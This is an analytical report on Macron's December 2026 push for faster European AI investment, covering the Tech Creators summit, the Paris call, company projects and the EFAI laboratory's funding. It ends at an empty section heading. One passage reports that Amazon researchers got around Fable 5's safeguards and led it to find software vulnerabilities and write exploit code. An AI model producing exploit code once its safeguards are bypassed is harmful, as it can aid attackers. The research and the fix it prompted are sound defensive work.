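# Macron's December 2026 appeal for faster AI investment in Europe

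## What was the Tech Creators summit, and why was it held?

The Tech Creators summit brought European political leaders and company heads to the Élysée Palace, the French president's residence in Paris, on 2 December 2026. French president Emmanuel Macron and Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten co-chaired it. It addressed Europe's lag behind the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) and in the chips and data centres that AI runs on. At the close, Macron told the participants that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate. Their ability to do so depends a good deal on money and on who in Europe has the power to spend it.

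### The meeting at the Élysée

The summit followed a seminar of the French and Dutch governments that opened the day, according to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). Some reports put the event a day later. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* dates the announcement to 3 December, but the photograph above the article shows the working session on Wednesday 2 December. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) also gives Wednesday as the day and places the companies' pledge just before Adopt AI, a separate French event.

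Three other leaders joined the hosts: Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), Alexander Stubb, president of Finland, and Andrej Plenković, prime minister of Croatia. Macron said they were meeting in "extraordinary mode" to discuss the gap with the two larger powers, and Plenković added that small states could help too, as the Croatian daily Glas Slavonije reported in *EU čelnici raspravljali o AI-ju* (2026). Such a meeting has no legal power to pass EU laws or approve EU spending, so parliaments, ministries and company boards still have to carry out whatever the leaders agreed.

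Eight companies were at the centre of the summit. ASML, from the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and every maker of the most advanced chips depends on them. Mistral AI, from France, develops AI models. Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland make telecommunications network equipment. Germany's SAP sells software that large firms use to manage their accounts, stocks and payrolls. Siemens, also German, makes industrial automation systems, factory software and trains. BMW builds cars and Airbus builds aircraft, so both came mainly as large potential users of AI. The Élysée described the eight as covering the whole value chain in a range of sectors. That description is generous for AI, because none of them makes the processors that fill AI data centres or runs a general-purpose cloud on the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's.

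The group already had a name before the December summit. In a joint statement on 2 September, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Europe will bridge the tech gap* (2026), France and the Netherlands promised to work with a "European Tech Creators Coalition". Industry would identify the projects worth investing in, and governments and the Commission would clear obstacles and create the conditions for building quickly. The two governments wanted this work to produce bankable projects and investment commitments, and the summit was the occasion for presenting some of them.

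### Why dependence had become urgent

The September statement is based on a chain of dependencies. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, needs computing power, which depends on semiconductors, which in turn depend on minerals, materials and specialised machines. Whoever controls one link can delay or cut off supplies to everyone who depends on it. Europe controls one link almost alone, through ASML, and the Government of the Netherlands and its French partner also credited it with a strong position in AI built into machines and vehicles. Their stated aim was for Europe to "remain indispensable" in this chain. This is more modest than self-sufficiency, but it would give Europe something to bargain with when others withhold their goods.

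Von der Leyen gave the summit a more immediate reason. She said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should therefore concentrate its investment where dependence was riskiest. She named no particular measure in the remarks that Hürriyet Daily News quoted, but she had explained her complaint about China at length to the French employers' federation on 27 August. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* (2026), she put the EU's dependence on China at more than 80 per cent for many critical raw materials and 90 per cent for some rare earths, and said that Europeans had seen this dependence used as leverage against them. Raw materials are not advanced technology, but chips and electric motors need them.

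The American case that most alarmed Europeans was the sudden withdrawal of an AI model in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, as it reported the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

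The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. The US Commerce Department was behind the order and had imposed a licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The trigger was security research by Amazon that found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some of its competitors', could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. This is the affected company's own account, and the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern.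 Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing before release.

The controls on Fable 5 ended on the evening of 30 June, after 18 days by the count in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and users regained access on 1 July. The government had approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for a wider group of American and foreign partners. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

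The order became widely known in Europe as the "kill switch". The National reported both the name and the alarm in European capitals in *Don't be a spectator* (2026). The reaction was sharper because France hosted both the G7 summit and VivaTech, the large annual technology fair in Paris, days after the order. In *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026), Reuters expected technological sovereignty to dominate both events and noted that alternatives to American AI remained scarce.

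The episode makes the European worry reasonable, even though nobody singled Europe out. It was short, it left Europeans with the previous generation of Claude models, and it affected American customers just as much. But the Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company with working nationality checks could have cut off only the foreigners, as the order required. Buying a data centre on European soil would not have helped, because the order applied to users by nationality, wherever the machines were. A comparable European model would have helped, as would a model whose files European users had already downloaded.

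European leaders had not settled whether Europe should develop frontier AI itself. In August von der Leyen listed state-of-the-art models among the things Europe "must control". Three weeks later, in her State of the Union address, she said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir, in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (2026), called this a major shift from 2025, when European AI had counted as essential to the continent's independence. The two positions are compatible if control means having a good enough European model rather than the best in the world, but keeping up with the frontier costs far more than following some way behind it. France and the Netherlands leaned towards the more expensive approach, and in September they wanted to "double down" on European action on frontier models.

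### Units and terms

Much of the argument over those bills depends on a few technical terms. *Compute* is the processing capacity that developers need to train AI models and run them for users. Most of it comes from *AI chips*, processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most of these are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed for drawing images on screens. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres.

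The usual measure of a large data centre is the power it can draw. One *gigawatt* is a billion watts, and a site drawing that much around the clock would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. The measure is convenient because power is often the hardest thing to obtain and because sites with different equipment can be compared. It is also rough, because newer chips do more work per watt, so two one-gigawatt sites can differ widely in how much they can compute.

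*Capital expenditure* is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings, power connections and chips. It excludes running costs such as electricity and salaries. American technology companies usually report capital expenditure by the year, whereas governments often announce totals over several years, so a five-year total has to be divided by five to compare it with an annual figure.

Public announcements also mix money at three stages. A *pledge* is an announced sum. It becomes a *commitment* when a contract or budget decision makes it legally binding, and a *disbursement* when the money is paid out. Pledges can take years to reach disbursement, and some never do. In August, for example, von der Leyen said that the EU was "mobilising" €20 billion for AI gigafactories, very large data centres with EU backing. The first call had drawn 77 non-binding proposals for 60 sites, and the Commission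 had opened a second call that summer.

Press reports convert between euros and dollars at different rates, so the conversions here use a single rate of $1.084 to the euro. Hürriyet Daily News applied that rate on 3 December when it converted €150 billion into $162.6 billion. It is not the European Central Bank's reference rate for the day of the summit, and a difference of ten cents would change a converted sum by about 9 per cent.

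### Who can spend what

National governments hold most of Europe's public money. Together they spend close to half of the EU's economic output, while the EU's own budget is roughly 1 per cent of its national income. A government can subsidise a chip factory or a data centre from its own budget, but large subsidies generally need the Commission's approval under the state-aid rules, which exist to stop richer countries from outbidding poorer ones. The rules don't even out national budgets, so Germany can still afford larger subsidies than Croatia.

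The Commission proposes and manages the EU budget, but member states decide its size unanimously, with the European Parliament's consent, for seven years at a time. The next period begins in 2028. For that period, von der Leyen spoke of more than €450 billion for the planned European Competitiveness Fund and the Horizon Europe research programme together. That money has to serve research and industry in general, not only AI.

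The European Investment Bank is owned by the EU member states. It borrows on the capital markets to fund loans that usually cover no more than half of a project's cost. Because the loans must be repaid, they suit a data centre with paying customers better than a laboratory whose results may never earn anything.

Private investors have by far the most money. Von der Leyen said that European households keep €10 trillion in bank accounts and that a large share of Europe's savings goes abroad. The National pointed out that some of it finances AI development in the United States. Governments can change the rules for banks, insurers and markets, though they cannot order savers to invest in European data centres. The Commission estimates that its proposed rule changes could release up to €470 billion of additional investment. Von der Leyen wanted agreement on them by the end of 2026, with a smaller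 group of willing states if all 27 could not agree. Public money can also absorb part of the risk, in the hope that private money follows. The private investment expected for each public euro is called *leverage*, and European investment plans are often optimistic about it.

Macron controls little of this money himself. The French government drafts the budget and parliament votes on it, and he is one of 27 national leaders in the European Council. He can call meetings, press other leaders and endorse projects. He had been doing so for months. At VivaTech in June, he defended his record on technology and argued that Europeans should favour European suppliers, as Lellouche reported in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (2026). But the French constitution bars a third consecutive term, and his second ends in May 2027, about five months after the summit. The computing target he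 had set in November runs to the end of 2028, so most of France's share of the cost will fall to his successor.

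## What did Macron ask for, and which figures are his?

Macron made his appeal in three statements, and only the first included figures for computing capacity and money. On 15 November he set a target of one gigawatt and spoke of about €50 billion. On 2 December, at the close of the Tech Creators summit, he told Europeans that they had to accelerate. On 3 December, at the Adopt AI conference in Paris, he called for more public and private investment and warned about junior employees.

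### The two December speeches

The press reported little of what Macron said at the Élysée. Hürriyet Daily News quoted him as saying there was "no other choice for Europeans [than] to accelerate on this road". He added that those present were convinced they could win the race and wanted to win it. *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (González, 2026), published by the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, used the remark about winning in its headline. In these remarks, Macron did not define winning or give a sum or deadline.

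Adopt AI opened the next day at the Grand Palais. *Macron says refusing to hire young people because of AI is ‘stupidity’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the business sequel to the AI Action Summit of February 2025. Adopt AI's first edition drew 20,000 people. Macron said again that Europe had no choice, and explained why at more length. *马克龙：欧洲必须参与AI竞争，不能只做中美技术消费者* (凤凰网, 2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix, gives a fuller version of the speech. Macron argued that Europeans who did not want merely to consume American or Chinese technology had to help shape the future by innovating, founding companies, adopting European AI products and making full use of European platforms.

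So the claim is conditional. Europe could instead buy AI from abroad, as most of the world does, and Macron's case depends on his judgement that relying on foreign AI is too dangerous. The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June partly supports that judgement, but it does not show how much Europe has to build for itself, or how fast.

Macron also told the audience that whoever adopted AI quickly would succeed in the economy of the future, and called the speed and scale of adoption a key factor in growth. Fast adoption can conflict with his wish for European products. A company in a hurry will often choose an American model because it is more capable or comes with software the company already uses.

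In this speech, Macron called for more public and private investment, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). Stenlund (2026), in *Macron ryter ifrån mot företagsledare*, adds that he wanted public investment to complement private capital so that Europe could rely less on American and Chinese technology. Macron treated energy as part of the problem too, since new data centres and advanced AI services need it. Stenlund gives no amount from him and no ratio of public to private money, so "complement" could mean a guarantee covering a tenth of the cost or the state paying half.

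Several outlets led with Macron's remarks on hiring, in which he called it "a stupidity" for companies to stop recruiting young people because a language model could do their work. InternetUA's *Макрон назвав дурістю відмову наймати молодь через розвиток ШІ* (2026), which relies on Reuters, also places the remark at Adopt AI on 3 December. He argued that a company will need today's trainee as a partner in ten years. "If there is no more junior, the AI will not be your partner," he said. He was referring to law, banking and accountancy, where he wanted AI to take over the drudgery of the early years so that beginners would learn the trade faster. He compared the choice with the one factories faced 30 years ago, saying that those that installed robots saved jobs and retrained their workers, while those that refused killed their plants.

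The comparison supports adopting AI better than it supports hiring juniors. A factory with robots could keep its staff partly because it won orders from factories without robots, and not every company can do that at once. His appeal to self-interest is also weaker because trainees change employers. A law firm that trains nobody can recruit from one that does, so each firm has a reason to leave training to others. Changing that incentive would probably take a subsidy or a rule, and Stanciuc reports no proposal for either.

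It is also unclear how much AI is to blame for young workers' difficulties. Stanciuc sets out American evidence on both sides. Unemployment among new entrants to the labour market has risen by more than 2.5 percentage points since 2023, while rates for older workers have stayed flat, and Goldman Sachs found that joblessness among young technology workers rose faster than the overall rate. Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, instead blamed post-pandemic overexpansion, policy uncertainty and tariffs. He found that the sectors most exposed to AI were not losing more jobs than others. But Perkins was writing in 2025, so his finding is little evidence of how the more capable models of late 2026 affect hiring.

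### The Paris call of 2 December

The participants' joint demands are in the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), which appeared on the evening of the summit. Its four parts cover a shared ambition, industrial projects that illustrate both the opportunity and the challenge, the conditions for success, and a joint call for action.

Government leaders and technology companies both signed the appeal. The Swedish government published what is evidently the same text under the title *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft* (Regeringskansliet, 2026) and filed it among Sweden's international agreements. That filing does not give it the force of a treaty, because companies do not conclude treaties with states. Hannasdotter (2026), in *Kristersson och Ericssons vd skrev under AI-upprop i Paris*, names Swedish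 prime minister Ulf Kristersson and Ericsson's chief executive among the signatories and reports that Sweden will host the next meeting. Representatives of 16 countries, including Germany, Finland, Sweden and Italy, attended the summit, according to 凤凰网. The number of signatories may differ.

In their joint statement, the signatories expect AI to disrupt advanced manufacturing, robotics, life sciences, aerospace and defence. They consider Europe's position in these industries at risk and want urgent action. Europe already has large and successful companies in most of these fields. The signatories' more immediate worry is that Airbus, BMW or Siemens could lose ground in their own markets, whereas Macron's talk of winning a race suggests catching up with the American developers of general-purpose models.

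凤凰网 reports no sum from the joint statement. The amounts reported around the summit come from the French presidency and from companies presenting projects.

The two host governments, France and the Netherlands, had described the conditions they wanted in more detail in September. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026), they asked the EU to tie its supply policy more closely to risk, make demand within Europe more predictable, and favour companies that add value inside the single market. They also wanted Europe to secure its lead in quantum technologies and in photonics, which uses light to carry and process information. Predictable demand matters for investment because a data centre needs paying customers for years after it is built. A government that promises to buy computing time may therefore help the project as much as one that subsidises the building.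 However, France and the Netherlands spoke only for themselves, and the other signatories of the Paris call may not share every item.

### The statement of 15 November

Macron gave his own figures on Sunday 15 November, looking back on a week that included a European summit on AI in Dublin and several meetings in Paris around the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. He also announced the Tech Creators summit then, so the figures belong to the run-up to the December appeal, not the appeal itself.

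Macron's target was one gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028, Njeh (2026) reported in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Macron said this would allow Mistral to stay in the competition or even go further, and two and a half weeks later he spoke of winning.

The gigawatt would require mobilising about €50 billion over five years, and Macron wanted this to happen as quickly as possible. That comes to €10 billion a year, or about $10.8 billion. The five years would end in November 2031, but the gigawatt is due by the end of 2028, about 25 months after the statement. At an even pace, Europe would have spent only about €21 billion by then. Either most of the money has to come early, or the €50 billion also covers later expenses such as replacement chips. Njeh's account does not specify which, and the answer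 depends on what a gigawatt costs.

"Mobilise" is also a weaker word than "spend". Politicians commonly use it for a total that includes private money they hope to attract, and Njeh does not report how the €50 billion would be split among governments, the EU and investors. The sum is therefore an estimate of need, and nobody has promised to pay it.

Macron made several other requests without putting numbers on them:

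- He wanted a common European strategy for building data centres. National governments now compete for the same investors, and a common plan could put sites where power is available. It would also oblige some governments to support projects in other countries.
- Part of the computing capacity should be reserved for European users. Otherwise an operator could sell all of it to the highest bidder, which might well be an American company. A reservation has a price, though, because investors will expect compensation if the operator has to turn away better-paying customers. Njeh gives no figure for the share.
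- A public-private "scale-up" fund, which Macron described as already in place, would make the largest investments in growing companies.
- A technological sovereignty fund was still at the planning stage. He named no amount for either fund.

He intended to defend this strategy in the negotiations on the next EU budget, where France has only one vote in 27.

Even if Europe meets the target, the capacity may come too late. Stenlund cites a report of 30 November by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's AI envoy, who warned that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to narrow the gap with its competitors. That period would end between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028, so a data centre that opened just in time for Macron's deadline would be at least seven months too late. Snabe counts 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain. These counts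 depend heavily on what qualifies as advanced, but Europe would trail China under any reasonable definition.

The published remarks of 2 December contain none of Macron's November figures. Hürriyet Daily News describes European computing capacity as a project of Mistral and ASML and says the Commission is working on the sovereignty fund, but it attributes no amount for either to Macron. Stenlund and 凤凰网 report no amount from him at Adopt AI. He may have repeated the gigawatt or €50 billion figure in passages that no newspaper quoted. Until a transcript shows that he did, both figures should be dated 15 November.

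### Whose figures are whose

The table lists the main figures in coverage of the appeal and notes where Macron gave none. "Status" distinguishes between pledges, commitments and money paid out, and treats targets and estimates as weaker than all three.

| Figure | Speaker | Date | Period | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt of computing capacity | Macron | 15 November 2026 | Before the end of 2028 | Target | Njeh |
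| About €50 billion | Macron | 15 November 2026 | Five years | Estimate of the money needed | Njeh |
| Scale-up fund: no amount | Macron | 15 November 2026 | None | Fund in place, according to Macron | Njeh |
| Technological sovereignty fund: no amount | Macron | 15 November 2026 | None | Plan | Njeh |
| Acceleration of European AI: no amount in the published remarks | Macron | 2 December 2026 | None | Appeal | Hürriyet Daily News |
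| More public and private investment: no amount in the press accounts | Macron | 3 December 2026 | None | Appeal | Stenlund |
| Up to €150 billion a year in additional GDP | French presidency | 2 December 2026 | By 2030–2035 | Estimate of economic benefit | Hürriyet Daily News |
| More than €3 billion for about 30 projects | 80 companies, through the French presidency | 2 December 2026 | None | Pledge | 凤凰网 |
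| 12 to 18 months to narrow the gap | Snabe, EU envoy | 30 November 2026 | Until late 2027 or mid-2028 | Warning | Stenlund |
| €109 billion of AI investment in France | Macron | February 2025 | None | Pledge | Stanciuc |

The largest figure from the summit, up to €150 billion a year, is the additional economic output that the French presidency expects from the eight companies' projects. Nobody has offered to invest that amount. The full €150 billion would equal a little under 1 per cent of the EU's annual output, which is a large effect for a handful of industrial projects. 凤凰网 points out that the presidency did not explain how it calculated the figure. Until the presidency publishes a method, the estimate offers little guidance on how much Europe should invest.

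The €3 billion is closer to real investment, but it concerns a different set of about 30 projects, including AI servers under European control and quantum computing. The average is roughly €100 million per project. The €150 billion of benefits should therefore not be read as a return on the €3 billion, and nobody has claimed that it is.

### Regulation as a condition for investment

Many supporters of faster investment want Europe to loosen its AI rules, but Macron said on 15 November that he would never set regulation against innovation, because people will not take up AI properly unless they trust it. If he is right, safety rules help create demand for the data centres he wants to build. This argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and schools, where one serious failure can put off buyers for years, and weaker for products that millions of people already use despite their doubts.

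He had acted on this view in the same week. On Monday 9 November, several heads of state and government, AI safety institutes and companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) by video conference. This declaration is separate from the similarly named Paris call of 2 December. It concerns the safety of frontier models worldwide, and its supporters include non-European governments and American companies. The Government of the Netherlands published the same text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

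The signatories agreed on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, rigorous evaluation standards, and quick results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. They also made three strategic commitments, one of which is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and test methods that keep pace with the models.

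Njeh reports Macron as saying that independent auditors would examine models before release, that the signatories would publish the conclusions and share them with all states, and that common procedures would govern the exchange of information after a major incident. Njeh names Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere among the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, adds Microsoft and reports that the companies also promised mechanisms for shutting models down.

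Audits before release would take developers time, and a company of Mistral's size has fewer people to spare for them than OpenAI does. That is a real objection for European investment, though a weaker one if the American companies submit to the same audits. It is uncertain whether they will. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the November call lacked means of enforcement, and the Dutch government classes the document as a diplomatic statement, which places no legal duty on companies. The signatories also have to agree on the common framework before anyone can audit a model against it.

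Macron called for a ban on AI that puts children at risk on 10 November, the day before the adoption of a charter at the Paris Peace Forum, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He had received a report from independent experts the same day. By his account, they found that early use of AI harmed children's learning and their relationships with other people, especially through chatbots in messaging services.

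Under the charter, models need certification before developers make them available to children. Australia, Britain, France and the European Commission signed it, along with universities, non-governmental organisations and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Macron called it a world first and wants to use the EU's AI Act to make the certification compulsory. A developer whose model failed could then lose access to young users across the EU, wherever the developer is based.

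## What did companies and governments commit at the summit?

On 2 December, companies and governments announced four joint projects by members of the Tech Creators group, about 30 more projects from 80 companies, and a research laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Only the laboratory announcement included figures for what backers would contribute.

### The four joint projects

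Accounts of the summit give no sum, completion date or contract for any of the four joint projects. They also differ on how firm the promises are. According to Hürriyet Daily News, BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML are "committing" to create chip design centres, whereas Yehaiten (2026) writes in *Intelligence artificielle* that they plan to.

Mistral and ASML want to develop European computing capacity for advanced AI models. This project comes closest to Macron's one-gigawatt target, so its size in megawatts is the most useful missing figure. ASML's role is also unclear. It doesn't run data centres for other companies, so it would probably contribute money or buy computing time. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 for a stake of about 11 per cent, but that money doesn't count towards the December 2026 pledges.

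The chip design centres of BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML would develop processors for AI in cars, aircraft and robots. Designers use software to design and simulate a chip's circuits before a factory makes it. Siemens is one of the three companies that dominate the market for this software, and BMW and Airbus know what their own products need. A chip in a car has to work for many years on little power, through heat and frost, but it needs far less speed than one in a data centre. European companies have a better chance in this market than in the market for data-centre chips.

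Even so, the centres would leave Europe dependent on other countries. Siemens built its chip design business largely by buying an American company, Mentor Graphics, in 2017, and in 2025 the US government briefly restricted sales of chip design software, including Siemens', to China. The centres would also need a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC for the most advanced chips, because no European company makes them.

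Airbus and Mistral will use AI to develop a new generation of low-emission aircraft. Yehaiten adds that the work covers design, certification and production. A language model may help soonest with certification, since a manufacturer's engineers spend years preparing the evidence that aviation authorities need to approve each new type of aircraft. A model could draft documents and check them against one another, although the engineers would still be responsible for every page. Airbus has aimed to bring its next single-aisle airliner into service in the second half of the 2030s, so any effect on emissions is many years away.

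BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for designing and testing vehicles and simulating their safety. A conventional crash simulation divides the car into millions of small elements and calculates how each one deforms, which can take many hours on a large computer. An AI model trained on thousands of earlier simulations can estimate the result in seconds, so engineers can try many more designs and run the full calculation only on the best ones. BMW has the data and Siemens already sells simulation software, so this project could produce something useful sooner than the other three, and probably at the lowest cost.

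Three of the eight companies, Ericsson, Nokia and SAP, do not appear in any of the four reported joint projects. Yehaiten describes these projects as several collaborations that the companies have already presented, so more may follow.

According to González, the large companies also called for faster administrative procedures and more resources for technology infrastructure. These requests make the pledges harder to interpret, because a company seeking quicker permits and public money has a reason to present ambitious plans and can blame slow governments if the plans fail. The requests may still be justified, since a data centre can't open without a building permit and a power connection.

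### The €150 billion estimate

The French presidency's estimate of up to €150 billion a year in extra GDP by 2030–2035 is about 0.8 per cent of the EU's 2025 GDP of roughly €18.5 trillion. The share would be smaller by 2035 because the economy will have grown.

Euronews introduced its report by saying that the projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, without mentioning GDP in that sentence, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for revenue or investment. GDP measures the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and investment can raise it by much more or much less than the amount invested. If a company invests €1 billion in American chips, the purchase itself adds almost nothing to European GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. Any gain comes later, if the chips help Europeans produce more.

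Yehaiten rightly calls the figure a projection. "Up to" makes it the top of a range, and the presidency has not given the lower end. The date is also imprecise. Reaching €150 billion by 2030 would require about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth in each of four years, which would be remarkable. Reaching it by 2035 would require less than 0.1 points a year, which would be hard to detect in the statistics.

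The presidency has published no method, so the best available check is the size of the companies. The eight had combined revenues of about €390 billion in 2024. Much of that went to suppliers, and GDP counts only the value a company adds to what it buys. If the eight add value equal to a third of their revenues, which is reasonable to assume for a group dominated by manufacturers, they now contribute €130 billion a year to GDP worldwide. The projects would therefore have to add more than that to European GDP alone.

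The eight companies can't plausibly produce the €150 billion gain through their own sales, and the new airliner would arrive too late to help. Most of the gain would have to come from other businesses that use the computing capacity, the chips and the models. A European economy that adopts AI widely could well become 0.8 per cent more productive by 2035, but much of that gain would come from American models too, or from European projects not presented at the Élysée. To credit the eight companies with the full amount, the presidency would have to show what would happen without their projects. That comparison is the hardest part of any such estimate, and without it the figure can't justify any particular amount of public spending.

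### How much of the €3 billion is new?

The 80 companies said their roughly 30 projects total more than €3 billion. Neither Hürriyet Daily News nor Yehaiten reports how much of that money is new.

One difficulty is that a "new" project may be one its company had never announced, or one the company would not have carried out without the summit. Suppose a firm decided in the spring to build a €100 million data centre and presented it in Paris in December. The investment is real, but the summit did not cause it. Companies often hold back announcements for high-profile events, and large companies have plenty of existing spending they could announce. ASML alone spent more than €4 billion on research and development in 2024.

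Some of the €3 billion may be the cost of projects rather than money companies have available. France and the Netherlands had asked industry in September for bankable projects, meaning projects sound enough for banks and investors to finance, and a company can present such a project before it has found the finance. Subsidies can also be counted twice. If a €100 million project includes €30 million of state aid, adding its full cost to a government's AI budget counts the €30 million twice.

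Even if every euro is new, the €3 billion total is only 6 per cent of the €50 billion that Macron said in November he wanted to mobilise over five years. A list of the projects with their owners, start dates and sources of finance would settle most of these questions, and the companies must already have most of that information.

### What EFAI is for

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started EFAI with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It will be a non-profit open-science laboratory, meaning its researchers will publish their results for anyone to use. Its founders want it to keep talented AI researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

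The laboratory is meant to fill a gap in European research. Some projects take too long for venture capital investors, who usually want their money back within about ten years, and need more computing power and engineering than a university can provide. In the United States, large technology companies have often paid for such work with profits from their other businesses. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, when hardly anyone could have predicted what it would earn. Few European companies can spend this way, so there is a good case for a public-private laboratory.

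The same example shows the weakness of open science as a route to sovereignty. OpenAI had no part in inventing the transformer, but it built ChatGPT on it and for years benefited from it more than Google did. Companies in California and Shenzhen will have the same access to EFAI's discoveries as companies in Paris, and they have far more computing power to exploit them. Europe would benefit from keeping the researchers who made the discoveries and the experience they gained, but only if they stay. Many researchers value the freedom to publish, which may attract some whom EFAI could not recruit with salaries.

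Reports of EFAI's research programme vary. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory for frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The Élysée emphasises what might come after large language models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a FrenchWeb article, gives models of the physical world as an example. These models learn to predict how a scene will develop, such as where a falling cup will land or how a car will slide on ice. Robots and vehicles need this ability, and Europe has large companies that make both.

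A small laboratory is better off developing a new kind of model than copying the existing kind with a fraction of its rivals' resources. The new approach could fail, or a larger company could succeed first, since American and Chinese developers also work on models of the physical world. EFAI's research is too long-term for venture capital, so it will not give European companies a substitute for foreign models such as Claude or GPT in 2028.

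### Who will run it, and when

EFAI's founders intend to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of legal body that EU states use for joint digital projects. The Council of the EU lists the Alliance for Language Technologies as an existing EDIC. An EDIC needs at least three member states and a decision by the Commission, which has promised to speed up the approvals for EFAI. An assembly of members appoints a director and makes the main decisions, including on the budget. Member states together hold a majority of the votes.

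Whether the laboratory itself becomes the consortium could matter a good deal, because private partners have pledged most of the identifiable money. If it does, governments will be able to outvote the companies that finance it. If the consortium only supplies public computing time to a separate non-profit organisation, the companies could have much more say. Governments would have reason to prefer the first arrangement, but it could worry researchers if seven ministries wanted a say in each appointment.

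Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, is the one publicly named member of EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The choice of director will better indicate how ambitious the laboratory is, because an advisory committee can suggest good research but doesn't hire staff or allocate computing time.

Telecompaper expects EFAI to start work in the second quarter of 2027, between four and seven months after the summit. By then the founders need legal approvals, a director, a first group of researchers and access to the machines. France will also change presidents in that quarter. An office with a few employees could open on time, but large-scale research is unlikely to be under way by June.

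### Reconciling EFAI's totals

The Élysée gives three figures for EFAI. The first stage will provide more than €1 billion. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and AMD, have made an initial commitment of €800 million over five years. The participating countries are planning to add 100 million GPU hours a year of public computing time, also for five years. (A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour.)

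Private funding accounts for €800 million of the total of more than €1 billion, and the sources suggest different explanations for the remaining €200 million or more. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the project as public computing time combined with the €800 million, which suggests that the remainder is the value of the computing time. Le Fil IA reports that the seven countries are pooling more than €1 billion in addition to the GPU hours, in which case the remainder would be other money, presumably public.

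The countries plan to provide 500 million GPU hours over five years. Dividing €200 million by that number gives a rough price of 40 cents an hour. That is too low to cover the full cost, because a chip that costs €30,000 including its share of the server, and runs without pause for five years, costs about 68 cents an hour before electricity. Commercial customers pay more, and at €2 an hour the public contribution would be worth €1 billion on its own. Forty cents could still be about right if governments counted only the running costs of machines they had already bought, or if "more than €1 billion" meant much more.

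Neither reading is certain, so it is safest to list the commitments separately, as €800 million from private partners and 500 million GPU hours from governments. On either reading, the €1 billion already includes the €800 million, so adding the two would count the private money twice.

The private money comes to €160 million a year, which is large for a university institute but small for an AI company. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single funding round in September 2025, more than twice what EFAI's partners have promised over five years. Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, runs data centres, and AMD designs AI chips, so they could contribute equipment or services instead of cash, which would leave EFAI less money for salaries. AMD is also an American company subject to American export controls, which is awkward for a laboratory that the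 Élysée presents as a step towards sovereign AI.

The governments' contribution is less firm than the companies'. The Élysée calls the €800 million a commitment, but no contract has been published, so it is better to treat it as a pledge. The countries are only "planning to support" EFAI with computing time.

### What 100 million GPU hours would buy

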